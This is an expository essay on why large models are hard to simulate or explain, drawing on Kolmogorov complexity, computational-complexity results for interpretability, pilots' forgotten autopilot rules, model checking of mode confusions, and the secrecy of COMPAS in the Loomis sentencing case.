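A person could take in only a tiny fraction of the information in a model like Mistral Large 4. Lautier puts the 4-bit version at about 610 gigabytes. A 1,000-page book with 3,000 characters per page holds about 3 megabytes, so an account of the model that filled the book would be about 200,000 times smaller than the model. Sarkar argues that explanations have to leave out more as models grow, because people can absorb only so much information before an explanation stops helping them. He says that anything short of a full list of the parameters and intermediate results loses part of what went into a decision.

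How much that loss matters depends on whether the details affect the output. Sarkar gives two contrasting examples from physics. Physicists know the equations for three bodies moving under one another's gravity, but they have no general formula for where the bodies will be later, so they have to calculate the motion step by step. Engineers, however, can predict a great deal about how water flows without knowing anything about its individual molecules.

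If a large model is like the three bodies, nobody can predict its output without doing most of the calculation. If it is more like water, a person could predict much of its behavior from a much simpler description. But engineers working with water usually want quantities such as pressure and speed, which average over huge numbers of molecules. To simulate a language model, a person has to get the particular words right, and a description of its general tendencies may not be enough for that.

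### Descriptions shorter than the model

Some researchers have looked for a firmer limit using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that gives the same output as the model for every input. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, so it makes little difference for very complex models.

Most possible models have no short description, because there are far more possible models than short descriptions. With two yes/no inputs, there are four cases. A model can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible models. With ten yes/no inputs, there are 1,024 cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models, a number with 309 digits.

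Very few of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models have a short exact description. A description is a string of bits, and there are two strings of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits and so on, so there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ strings of 100 bits or less. Each string can describe at most one model, so fewer than one in 2⁹²³ of the possible models has an exact description that short. Even descriptions of up to 1,022 bits would cover less than half of the models, and listing a model's answer in every case takes only 1,024 bits.

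Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same count to explanations that are allowed to make mistakes. For most possible models, allowing mistakes doesn't help much. If someone randomly picks a model with ten inputs, a given description has less than a one in 2¹⁸⁴ chance of matching at least three quarters of its answers. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ short descriptions, so it is extremely unlikely that any of them will match that well.

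Rao's proof of this works for descriptions up to about 18 per cent of the length of the full table of answers. Rao claims that it also holds for descriptions almost as long as the table, but that can't be right, because a description about half as long as the table could list the correct answers for half of the cases and give the more common answer for the others. It would be wrong in at most a quarter of cases, and usually in fewer.

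None of this applies directly to trained models, because training does not pick models at random. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs, so a table of its answers to them would have 10⁵⁰ entries. The compressed version of Mistral Large 4 is only about 5 trillion bits, yet it can produce an answer to every one of them. Any language model that fits on a computer is therefore one of the rare cases with a description far shorter than its table of answers. Such models exist because language has patterns, and training adjusts the parameters to fit them.

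To grasp a model like this exactly, though, a person would need a description much shorter than the list of its parameters, and nobody knows whether one exists. No general procedure can find the shortest description of every model, because the length of that description, called its Kolmogorov complexity, is uncomputable. Lautier reports that one compressed version takes up only 233 gigabytes, but nobody has published a measurement of what the compression loses, and a person could not read that much anyway.

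There is some evidence that large networks contain more than they need. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network with random starting values probably contains a much smaller one that would perform just as well if trained alone. But two networks can be equally accurate and still give different outputs for many inputs, so the smaller network would be a replacement for the large one, not an exact description of it. The same applies to a sparse network that uses few connections from the start.

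Rao's main result is that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. This is nearly true by definition. A shorter program that agreed with the model on every input would itself describe the model, so the model's Kolmogorov complexity could be no greater than that program's length. The theorem does not show how many inputs the explanation gets wrong or whether those inputs matter.

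Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities with explanations that people can understand and that have negligible error. His theorem about simpler explanations can't establish this on its own, because an explanation that was wrong about one input in a trillion would be consistent with the theorem, and most regulators would probably accept it.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) includes a similar result about how well an AI system can match the world. If a system has a complete description shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of the true relationship between inputs and outputs, it cannot match that relationship perfectly. The paper calls this the "most naive" bound and notes that it rules out a perfect match without clearly showing how much worse the system's predictions must be.

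Rao examines the size of the errors for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs. Someone could describe such a model approximately by dividing the range of each input into ten parts and recording one typical output for each combination. This takes 100 entries for two inputs and 10 billion for ten. Rao takes this growth as a reason models with many inputs are hard to explain.

But the grid shows only that a description of that length is enough, and a much shorter one may exist. A weighted sum with ten inputs needs only ten weights and a constant, however many entries its grid would have. Rao also gives a minimum length, but it grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, so it does not show that the description must grow as fast as the grid.

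Description length is a poor measure of how hard a model is to simulate. Rao suggests that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the mental effort needed to understand a model, but this measure ignores running time. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, has a short description but takes a huge number of steps. A decision tree with a billion leaves may have a very long description, but a person can reach any one of its answers in 30 questions.

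In the discussion of *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, a commenter suggests using Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This is an improvement, but it still gives time very little weight. With a base-2 logarithm, a program that is 1,000 bits long and takes a trillion steps scores about 1,040. The trillion steps add only 40 to the score, although a person would need more than 30,000 years to carry them out at one step per second.

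### Questions that are hard even for computers

People who want to simulate a model often have a further question, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a loan. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). They compared three types of model with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output: weighted sums with a threshold, neural networks, and decision diagrams, which include decision trees.

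For a weighted sum, the smallest change that alters the answer is easy to find. Suppose a bank gives an applicant 5 points for having a job and 2 for owning a home, subtracts 4 for a missed payment, and approves the loan if the total is at least 1. A homeowner with a job and no missed payments has 7 points. Losing her job would lower her total the most, but she would still have 2 points and get the loan. If she also missed a payment, her total would fall to −2 and the bank would refuse her. It therefore takes at least two changes to alter the decision, and a computer can find them by ranking the possible changes by their effect.

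This shortcut does not work for neural networks, because the effect of one change can depend on the others. Trying every combination of up to five changes to 100 inputs would mean running the network about 79 million times. Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

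The table shows their results for four questions. "Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs alter the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
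| Is there a set of at most *k* inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every label except "fast" means that no fast method is known. A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

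Neural networks are never easier to analyze than decision trees or weighted sums, which fits the common view that neural networks are less interpretable. But the simpler models can be hard too. Finding the smallest set of inputs that settles an answer is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting is as hard for weighted sums as for neural networks, at least by this classification, though Barceló and colleagues add that the count is easy to approximate for a weighted sum but not for a neural network.

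Under some technical assumptions, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This gives some support to the belief that deep networks are harder to interpret than shallow ones, although the proof covers only networks whose parameters have a limited number of digits.

These results are about explaining a model's answers rather than producing them. The table shows that some counterfactual questions may remain hard even for a person who has all of the parameters and a computer. A team of a million people would face the same difficulty, since the number of combinations can double with each new input. The table does not show that forward simulation is hard, because a computer can run all three types of model quickly.

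Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure captures human understanding, and they note that the ranking of models depends on the question asked. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from individual decisions to questions about a model's overall behaviour. Both papers use worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse than the table suggests. The difficulty also depends on size. For any model with ten yes/no inputs, a computer can answer all four questions by running the model on all 1,024 cases and comparing the results, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this method.

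## How users' mental models lose rare conditions

A person who can't carry out a model's calculations can still try to predict its output from a mental model, as the loan broker did after years of watching the bank's decisions. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods’ Classical Results*, describes in detail how such mental models go wrong. He studied airline pilots and autopilots, so his account applies to machine learning only by analogy.

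An autopilot has modes, each of which does one job, such as holding an altitude or climbing at a set rate. Engineers wrote fixed rules that determine when it switches from one mode to another. Javaux estimates that the aircraft he studied had more than one hundred of these rules, or even more than two hundred. Many pilots flew well but had gaps in their knowledge of the rules, even though they used the system every day.

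### What experienced pilots did not know

Javaux took this puzzle from *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), in which Sarter and Woods surveyed pilots of the Boeing 737-300 and tested 20 pilots in a simulator. In the survey, 45 per cent of respondents agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system, which includes the autopilot. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire replied, and those who had run into trouble may have been keener to answer, so the true share may be lower.

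The researchers tested 20 pilots in a simulator rather than relying on the pilots' opinions of their own knowledge. Fourteen had flown highly automated aircraft, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on the 737-300. Each pilot flew for an hour from Los Angeles towards San Francisco while the researchers set tasks and asked questions. Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most of the 20 struggled with unusual situations.

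One of these was an abandoned take-off. Pilots usually practise this at high speed, where pulling back the throttles is enough. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, will push the throttles forward again unless the pilot switches it off first. When Sarter and Woods asked how the pilots would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 pilots left out this step.

Another was leaving the approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams to the runway. Seven pilots did not know how to switch this mode off once the autopilot had locked on to the beams. Five thought they could do it by choosing another mode that controls climb and descent, such as altitude hold, but that has no effect at that stage of the flight.

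### Counting the checks in a rule

To explain these gaps, Javaux first had to establish what the rules were. He described 44 of them, covering four modes of the Boeing 737-EFIS, a group of aircraft that includes the 737-300. The operations manual was sometimes incomplete or wrong, so he also used a maintenance manual, simulator sessions, and interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer. Some gaps in pilots' knowledge may therefore exist simply because the manual left things out.

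Javaux then tried to measure how hard each rule was to apply, using the average number of conditions a pilot must check before she knows whether the mode will change. Under one rule, the autopilot enters vertical speed mode if three conditions hold: it is already levelling off at a chosen altitude, the pilot selects a new altitude, and the new altitude differs from the old one by more than 100 feet.

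For this rule, the pilot checks an average of 1.75 conditions. Javaux does not state the odds behind this figure, but it is correct if each condition is equally likely to be true or false. The pilot always checks the first condition. Half of the time it is false and she can stop, so she checks the second condition only half of the time. She checks the third only when the first two are both true, which is a quarter of the time. The average is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75.

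With these odds, extra conditions barely change the measure. A rule that joined ten conditions with AND would need an average of 1.998 checks, and the average would stay below 2 however many conditions were added. The result also depends heavily on the odds. If each of the three conditions were true 99 per cent of the time, the pilot would need 2.97 checks on average.

The measure did identify one known difficulty. The three rules for selecting altitude hold, level change and vertical speed, which become complicated during an approach, scored well above the rest. But Javaux concluded that the measure could not predict which errors pilots would make. Like an operation count, it measures the work of applying a rule that the person already knows in full, and many of the pilots had learned a shorter rule than the real one. A pilot who has forgotten a condition has fewer checks to do, so the rule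 seems easier to her when she is about to misapply it.

The measure also treats each rule separately, whereas pilots learn many similar rules. Javaux therefore turned from the difficulty of applying rules to how people remember them, and proposed two ways in which memory simplifies them.

### Conditions that are almost always met

The first is frequential simplification, in which people forget a condition because it is almost always met when they use the rule. Javaux's main example is the altitude-hold mode. It engages only if the pilot presses a switch while the glideslope mode, which follows the radio beam down to the runway, is off.

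Pilots use this rule several times on a normal flight, nearly always with the glideslope mode off. The condition that the mode must be off therefore rarely affects what they see, and some pilots forget it. They remember a simpler rule, that pressing the switch makes the aircraft hold its altitude. This rule fails when an air traffic controller asks for a level-off late in an approach, with the glideslope mode on. Javaux reports that pilots then press the switch repeatedly without success.

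Pilots in Sarter and Woods' survey described the same thing happening in flight. During a final descent, a controller suddenly told a crew to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and then the mode for selecting a heading, but neither engaged, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems. Six pilots reported this kind of trouble, which matters because it happens close to the ground and sometimes in busy airspace.

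Javaux distinguishes how often a condition is met from how often pilots use the rule at all. A rule that seldom applies leaves a weak memory, and a pilot may forget it completely. His example is a safety feature that automatically changes the autopilot's mode when an aircraft in vertical speed mode slows to more than 5 knots below the chosen speed, so that the aircraft can speed up. Few pilots see this often, and some do not know it can happen.

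Sarter and Woods' simulator results fit this part of the account less well. When they asked what would happen if the aircraft climbed too steeply in vertical speed mode, nine of the 14 experienced pilots answered correctly, compared with none of the six who were finishing their training. Most of the experienced pilots had evidently learned a rule that rarely applies, so frequency alone does not determine what people remember. The pilots may have learned the rule because an unexpected mode change is memorable even if it happens only once. In the survey, 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, and the change caused by climbing too steeply was the most common.

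### Exceptions to a general pattern

Javaux's second mechanism is inferential simplification, in which people notice a pattern in several rules and extend it to a case that is an exception. Looking for patterns is usually a sensible way to learn. For example, pushing or pulling hard enough on the control column overrides any of the four modes Javaux studied, so a pilot can remember one rule instead of four.

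The mechanism causes trouble when modes look alike but follow different rules. In several climbing and descending modes, the autopilot levels the aircraft off as it approaches the altitude the pilot selected. The go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away after an abandoned landing, seems to belong to the same group because it controls the climb, closely resembles the take-off mode, and usually ends with the same levelling off.

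But the go-around rule has two extra conditions. The selected altitude must be more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the mode engages, and the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, must be in a suitable position. If either condition fails, the autopilot will not level the aircraft off, and the aircraft may climb through the selected altitude.

Here the two mechanisms produce the same mistake. Go-arounds are rare, so pilots remember the rule only weakly. When one happens, both extra conditions are usually met, so pilots tend to forget them. They remember only that the aircraft climbs and then levels off at the selected altitude, which is what they would expect from the general pattern. A pilot who has forgotten the exception can't notice the missing conditions by comparing this rule with the others, because it now fits them.

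A display could remind the pilot, and the 737 has a red light that comes on when the stabiliser is in the wrong position. Javaux thinks it is inadequate. The light is steady and at the edge of the pilot's vision, and it comes on during a phase of flight when she is concentrating on a single display. It also does not indicate that the aircraft may fail to level off.

Javaux recommends designing autopilots so that modes that look alike behave alike. This has become more important as the number of modes has grown. Javaux (2005), in *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*, counts about 20 modes on the Boeing 737, 42 on the Airbus A340 and 44 on the Airbus A380. He also reports spending 2002 to 2004 studying whether the two Airbus autopilots behaved consistently.

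### Why overall accuracy hides the gap

An invented example shows why someone can use a simplified rule for years without noticing that it is incomplete. Suppose a condition is met 99 per cent of the time, and when it is not met, the system does the opposite of what the simplified rule predicts. One user has forgotten the condition but makes no other mistakes. Another remembers it but makes careless mistakes 2 per cent of the time, in all kinds of cases. The table shows how many correct predictions each would make in 10,000 cases.

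| Cases | User who forgot the condition | Careless user who remembers it |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 where the condition is met | 9,900 | 9,702 |
| 100 where it is not met | 0 | 98 |
| All 10,000 | 9,900 (99%) | 9,800 (98%) |

The first user has the better overall score but is wrong every time the condition matters. She would outscore the second user on a test that sampled cases at random. If the condition mattered in half of the test cases, she would score 50 per cent and the second user would still score 98.

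The first user learns about exceptions slowly from experience. She has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in 50 cases and a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in 100. When an exception occurs, she has to notice it and work out the cause. Sarter and Woods found that this can be difficult even for people who are looking directly at the display. When they simulated the loss of the glideslope signal, the only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong.

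### How strong the evidence is

Javaux calls his 1998 results preliminary. He relied on interviews with instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena to estimate how often each condition was met, though ideally he would have observed real flights and recorded flight data. He admits this method was inaccurate, because the instructors gave their own impressions and some rarely flew ordinary flights.

Javaux reports that his account explained most if not all of the difficulties that instructors and earlier researchers had described. The instructors also confirmed several difficulties that he had predicted but nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but the same instructors had supplied the frequencies and described many of the problems. Javaux does not say how many predictions he made or how many failed. A fair test would also include conditions that pilots remember but, on his account, should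 forget.

Pilots may also fail for other reasons. Javaux himself points out that selecting altitude hold during an approach takes two stages, because the pilot must first leave the glideslope mode, and leaving it has its own complicated rules. A pilot could remember that the glideslope mode must be off and still not know how to turn it off. This may have been true of the seven pilots in the simulator who knew no way of leaving the approach mode. The five who expected another mode to replace it are better evidence of a forgotten condition.

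In other cases, pilots had the knowledge but did not recall it. When Sarter and Woods asked directly about the autothrottle, three of the 16 pilots who had left it out of their procedure realised they had missed a step. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that people can recite but fail to apply when they need them. Such a pilot might get full marks on a written test but would make the same mistake in the air as someone who had never known the rule.

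Someone who has forgotten a condition needs to learn it again, while someone with inert knowledge needs practice in the situations where it applies. Javaux and Sherry (1999), in *How a cognitive tutor can improve pilot knowledge of mode transitions*, describe teaching software to counteract both kinds of simplification. Javaux (2002) discusses the subject more generally in *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*. A finite state system has a limited number of distinct states, as an autopilot does if we consider only its modes. The paper's subtitle attributes users' knowledge to implicit learning, which is learning without deliberate effort.

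### Comparing a mental model with the real system

If researchers write down both a system's rules and a user's simplified version of them, a computer can find every situation in which the two disagree. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) did this with model checking, which explores every state a system can reach instead of testing a sample.

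His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew simulated missions. One crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain selected that altitude and armed the capture function, which makes the autopilot level off there. As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and nothing was left to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

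Rushby gave his imaginary pilot a simple belief, that once she arms the capture function, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or she disarms it. He also kept his description of the autopilot simple, for example by recording only whether the aircraft was near the selected altitude or had reached it, rather than its exact altitude. He then used a program called Murφ to check whether the pilot's belief ever differed from what the autopilot was set to do.

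The program found the captain's mistake in 0.24 seconds. In the sequence it found, the pilot arms the capture function, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a rate of climb. Two other researchers, Leveson and Palmer, had already found this problem by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added their repair, the program found a new disagreement, because pressing the altitude-hold button would now disarm the capture function without the pilot expecting it. He fixed that, and the program found another. After a further change, the program explored every state and found none.

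Rushby also tested a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could flip at any moment. He added a light showing whether the function was armed and assumed she checked it before every action. Her belief was then correct after each action. This is a good argument for displaying information instead of asking people to remember it, but a real pilot may not look at the light every time, as Javaux's example of the stabiliser warning shows.

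The method finds possible mistakes, but it does not show how often people make them. Rushby chose the pilot's belief because it seemed plausible; he did not measure what any pilot thought. He also says he does not know whether his description matches the real autopilot. To make the beliefs more realistic, he suggested starting with what pilots learn in training, simplifying it in the way Javaux describes, and checking the result against the system.

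Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, tried this on a small scale with the Airbus A320. If the aircraft exceeded its maximum permitted speed while descending in one mode, the autopilot would switch to another mode that aimed for the selected altitude. That altitude is normally below a descending aircraft, but late in an approach pilots set it to the height they would need for a go-around, which can be above them. If they then extended the flaps too early, the maximum permitted speed dropped, the autopilot switched modes, and the aircraft began to climb when they expected it to descend. This happened several times on airline flights.

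Crow and colleagues assumed that pilots would forget such a rare mode change, so they left it out of the mental model. The program then found a disagreement that matched the real incidents. The researchers already knew about the incidents and chose the omission themselves, so this did not test whether the method can predict an unknown problem. It does show that designers could have found the problem before the aircraft flew if they had thought to leave out that rule. Airbus later offered a different design, in which the autopilot stays in the same mode and reduces the rate of descent.

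### How small a mental model can safely be

Since people inevitably simplify, it would help to know which conditions they can safely forget. Crow and colleagues describe a study in which seven Airbus instructors and test pilots considered 268 mode changes on the A340 and rated how important it was to know each condition, from 1 (not at all important) to 4 (very important). The researchers included conditions with an average rating above 2.5 in what they call a minimal safe mental model.

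For example, a pilot can engage both of the aircraft's autopilots only if several conditions hold. The experts thought the pilot should know that the aircraft must be in or preparing for approach mode and flying within certain speed limits. The minimal model leaves out two other conditions, each of which the experts rated only 1.5 on average: the aircraft's nose must be between 10 degrees below the horizon and 22 degrees above it, and the aircraft must be banked at less than 40 degrees.

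This may have been a mistake, because a condition that hardly ever matters on a normal flight may matter a great deal in an emergency. In his 2005 talk, Javaux discusses an airliner that crashed into the sea near Sharm el-Sheikh. The captain seems to have kept trying to engage the autopilot while the aircraft was at an abnormal angle, where it could not work. Javaux suggests that the captain either did not realise the angle was abnormal or did not know, or had forgotten, that it prevented the autopilot from engaging. However, investigators had not finished their work at the time, and the experts had rated a different aircraft and the special case of using two autopilots.

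Crow and colleagues recognise that expert ratings have limits. The experts agreed about some mode changes but differed widely about others. They looked for danger by recalling incidents and difficult cases, so they could easily miss a combination they had never come across. The researchers propose using model checking to test whether each minimal model is safe.

Computer scientists have also defined a stricter goal, called full control. A mental model gives full control if the user always knows which commands the system will accept and which changes the system might make by itself. A program can look for the smallest such model by merging states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. No such model exists if the system accepts different commands in two situations that look identical to the user and that she reached in the same way.

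How far a user's mental model can shrink depends on what the user needs to predict. Rushby's repaired autopilot has four modes and a capture function that is either armed or disarmed, and the final design allows seven of the eight combinations. A pilot who only wants to know whether the aircraft will level off needs to distinguish two states, armed and disarmed. For full control, she also needs to know that the capture button has no effect while the autopilot is levelling off, which adds a third state.

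### From autopilots to machine learning

Javaux could identify a forgotten condition because he had the complete rule to compare with the pilot's version. A researcher could do the same with the bank's loan rule or with a small decision tree. Nobody has a list of rules for a large neural network, so a researcher can compare a user's beliefs only with the network's outputs.

Model checking is also hard to apply to language models. Rushby could ignore the exact altitude because he knew that only certain altitudes would change the mode. For a language model, nobody knows in general which details of the input can be ignored, since a small change in wording may alter the answer. Trying every input isn't feasible either, because a language model has vastly more possible inputs than the tens of millions of states that Rushby says programs like his routinely examine.

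A rare condition may also be missing from the mental models of machine learning users because they never learned it. Pilots study the autopilot in a classroom and a simulator before they fly with it, so they often knew the rule once. People who use a language model usually learn what to expect by seeing whatever answers it happens to give them. Suppose a model behaves unusually in 200 kinds of case, each making up one in 10,000 of its uses. Together they account for 2 per cent of all uses. Someone who has used the model 1,000 times will have seen, on average, only about 19 of the 200 kinds. Her expectations could be right for nearly everything she has asked, and she would still not know about most of the kinds of case where they will fail.

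Some experiments with small models have produced similar mistakes. In the New York apartment study, people who could not see inside the model wrongly expected it to allow for an odd layout. This resembles inferential simplification, because they extended a reasonable pattern to an exception. But the pattern may have come from their own knowledge of apartments rather than from the ten practice prices. Pilots generalise from one autopilot mode to another, but users of machine learning may also generalise from how a sensible person would behave.

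Some participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* predicted the AI's output well but stated the wrong rule, which makes them closer to Javaux's pilots. They had seen explanations, though, and had used the system only within an experiment, so their results are not evidence that long experience makes people forget rare conditions.

The behaviour of a machine learning model may also change. Pilots faced a similar problem with flight management software. During Sarter and Woods' survey, they were using three slightly different versions, which required different formats for some entries, so an entry that worked on one aircraft could fail on another. These differences were the most common cause of trouble in the 54 reports pilots made about entering data.

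An update to a machine learning system can change its behaviour without any visible change in how people use it. Suppose an assistant handles 90 out of 100 kinds of task correctly, and a user has learned to check the other ten. The developer then releases a version that fixes eight of those ten but gets four of the original 90 wrong. The assistant now handles 94 kinds of task correctly. But if the user keeps relying on what she learned, she will accept wrong answers on four kinds of task, where before she accepted none, and will waste time checking eight that are now correct.

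Training could help users, as it does pilots, by showing them rare cases they would not otherwise meet. Instructors can go through an autopilot's rules and stage each exception in a simulator. But a company that trains its staff to use a language model can show them only the failures that someone has already found, and may have to look for new ones after every update. An explanation might also remind a user of a condition, if it mentions the right one.

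## Models kept secret by their owners

COMPAS, the reoffending score used in American courts, may be simple enough for a person to simulate, but its owner keeps it secret, so nobody outside the company can try. Mistral Large 4 is too complex for a person to simulate, even though anyone can download it.

### What an owner can withhold

Owners rarely withhold everything. The bank in the earlier example might tell applicants which facts it uses but not how it weighs them, or tell them their scores but not the score they need. The table shows what each omission prevents.

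| What the owner withholds | What an outsider cannot do |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Calculate any output, for the original input or a changed one |
| Features (the facts used as inputs) | Know which facts to enter, or which changes could matter |
| Thresholds | Turn a score into a decision, or see how close a case was to the line |
| Training data | Judge which kinds of case the model has rarely met (she can still calculate outputs) |
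| System instructions | Know the complete input, even if she has the parameters |
| Reasoning text | See the intermediate steps that might help her predict the answer to a changed question |
| Notice of updates | Know whether what she has learned about the model still applies |

System instructions are text that a company adds to a user's message before a language model processes it. Someone who had a chatbot's parameters but not its instructions would calculate the answer to a different input. Some language models also generate reasoning text before their final answer. Anyone with the parameters, the complete input and any random numbers involved could reproduce this text, so withholding it mainly affects people who rely on a mental model. They lose a possible clue to how the model would treat a similar question, although the text may not show what determined the answer.

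A person can learn how a model behaves without seeing its parameters, as the loan broker did. But she had to see many decisions and know the facts behind each one, and the bank had to keep using the same rule. An owner who hides the features, or changes the model without telling anyone, makes this much harder.

### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The judge then received a report with a COMPAS assessment attached. The assessment showed Loomis's risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending as three bars on a scale from one to ten, and all three were high. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime,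 Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totalled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated it as a trade secret and did not disclose how it calculated the scores or weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check a score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). All seven justices agreed on the result, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

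Earlier cases had held that a judge may not rely on a report that the defendant has no chance to see and answer. The court thought Loomis's position was different because he and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. The assessment listed 21 questions with his answers, such as his number of arrests (12), and he could point out any wrong answers. He could also argue that other facts about him showed the scores were inaccurate.

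This lets a defendant check the inputs but not the calculation. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with 4 years in work and 3 late payments. She can confirm that both numbers are right, but unless she knows the rule, she can't discover that she scored 6 and should have got the loan. Similarly, Loomis could correct an arrest count but could not say how much the correction should lower his score.

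The court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes a COMPAS assessment must carry a warning to the judge that the company has kept the weighting of factors secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities.

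A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful with the score, but not in which direction it might be wrong or by how much. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that is hard to follow when a judge cannot check the score.

Loomis's case was a weak test of the harm from secrecy, because the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the assessment. Loomis's lawyer accepted that he would have had no complaint about the sentence if COMPAS had not come up. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017, as SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records. This left the Wisconsin ruling in place but did not endorse it.

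### Why nobody in court could say how COMPAS used gender

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took gender into account. The state agreed that it did but disagreed about how. Loomis contended that the program treated gender as a factor linked to crime. The state said that Wisconsin used the same assessment for men and women and then compared each person with a group of the same gender.

Being male can raise the score under one account and lower it under the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose a man and a woman with identical histories each have a raw score of 20. If the program adds 3 points for being male and compares everyone with the same group, the man's final score will be at least as high as the woman's. If the program instead compares people only with their own gender, the man's score could be lower. Men reoffend more often on average, so a raw score of 20 might be higher than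 55 per cent of men's scores and 75 per cent of women's. On a ten-point scale, the man would then get 6 and the woman 8.

The court did not settle which account was right, and did not need to, because Loomis objected to any use of gender. It concluded that using gender made the scores more accurate. But a lawyer could not have told a judge what a female client's score would have been if she were a man, or even whether it would have been higher or lower.

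Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the history and accuracy of its product, but the court refused without giving a reason, which Abrahamson called a mistake. A brief might have answered some of the justices' questions, though the company could still have left out the formula.

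An expert witness for Loomis testified that a sentencing court does not know whether COMPAS compares a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court said that the comparison group was a national sample and that nobody had yet completed a study to check the scores against a Wisconsin population. A person would need the comparison group's figures as well as the formula to calculate a final score, because the same raw score can rank differently in different groups.

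Researchers who collect defendants' records and scores can find patterns in them but can't always tell which inputs produced the patterns. If the people with the most arrests are nearly always those who were first arrested young, a rule that counts arrests will give much the same scores as a rule based on age at first arrest. To tell the two rules apart, the researchers would need to submit two cases that differ in only one fact, and the model's owner can refuse to let them.

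The same difficulty affects the best-known criticism of COMPAS. The court cited an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Even if ProPublica was right about the errors, they do not show that race is an input, because facts that differ between the groups, such as arrest records, could produce the same result.

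### Why owners keep models secret

Companies often say they would not invest in a model if they had to give it away. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes this argument about training data in its challenge to a California disclosure law. *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that xAI told a court that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data and that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming ownership of personal data and copyrighted works it got from other people.

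That reply does not fully answer the argument about investment, because choosing and cleaning data takes work even when the data came from others. A better reply is that a company can disclose less than a rival would need, for example by describing the kinds of data it used without releasing the data. This compromise is harder with a small scoring rule, because a defendant needs the weights to check a score, and the weights are also most of what the company has to sell. A government that buys such a rule could pay more for the right to publish it.

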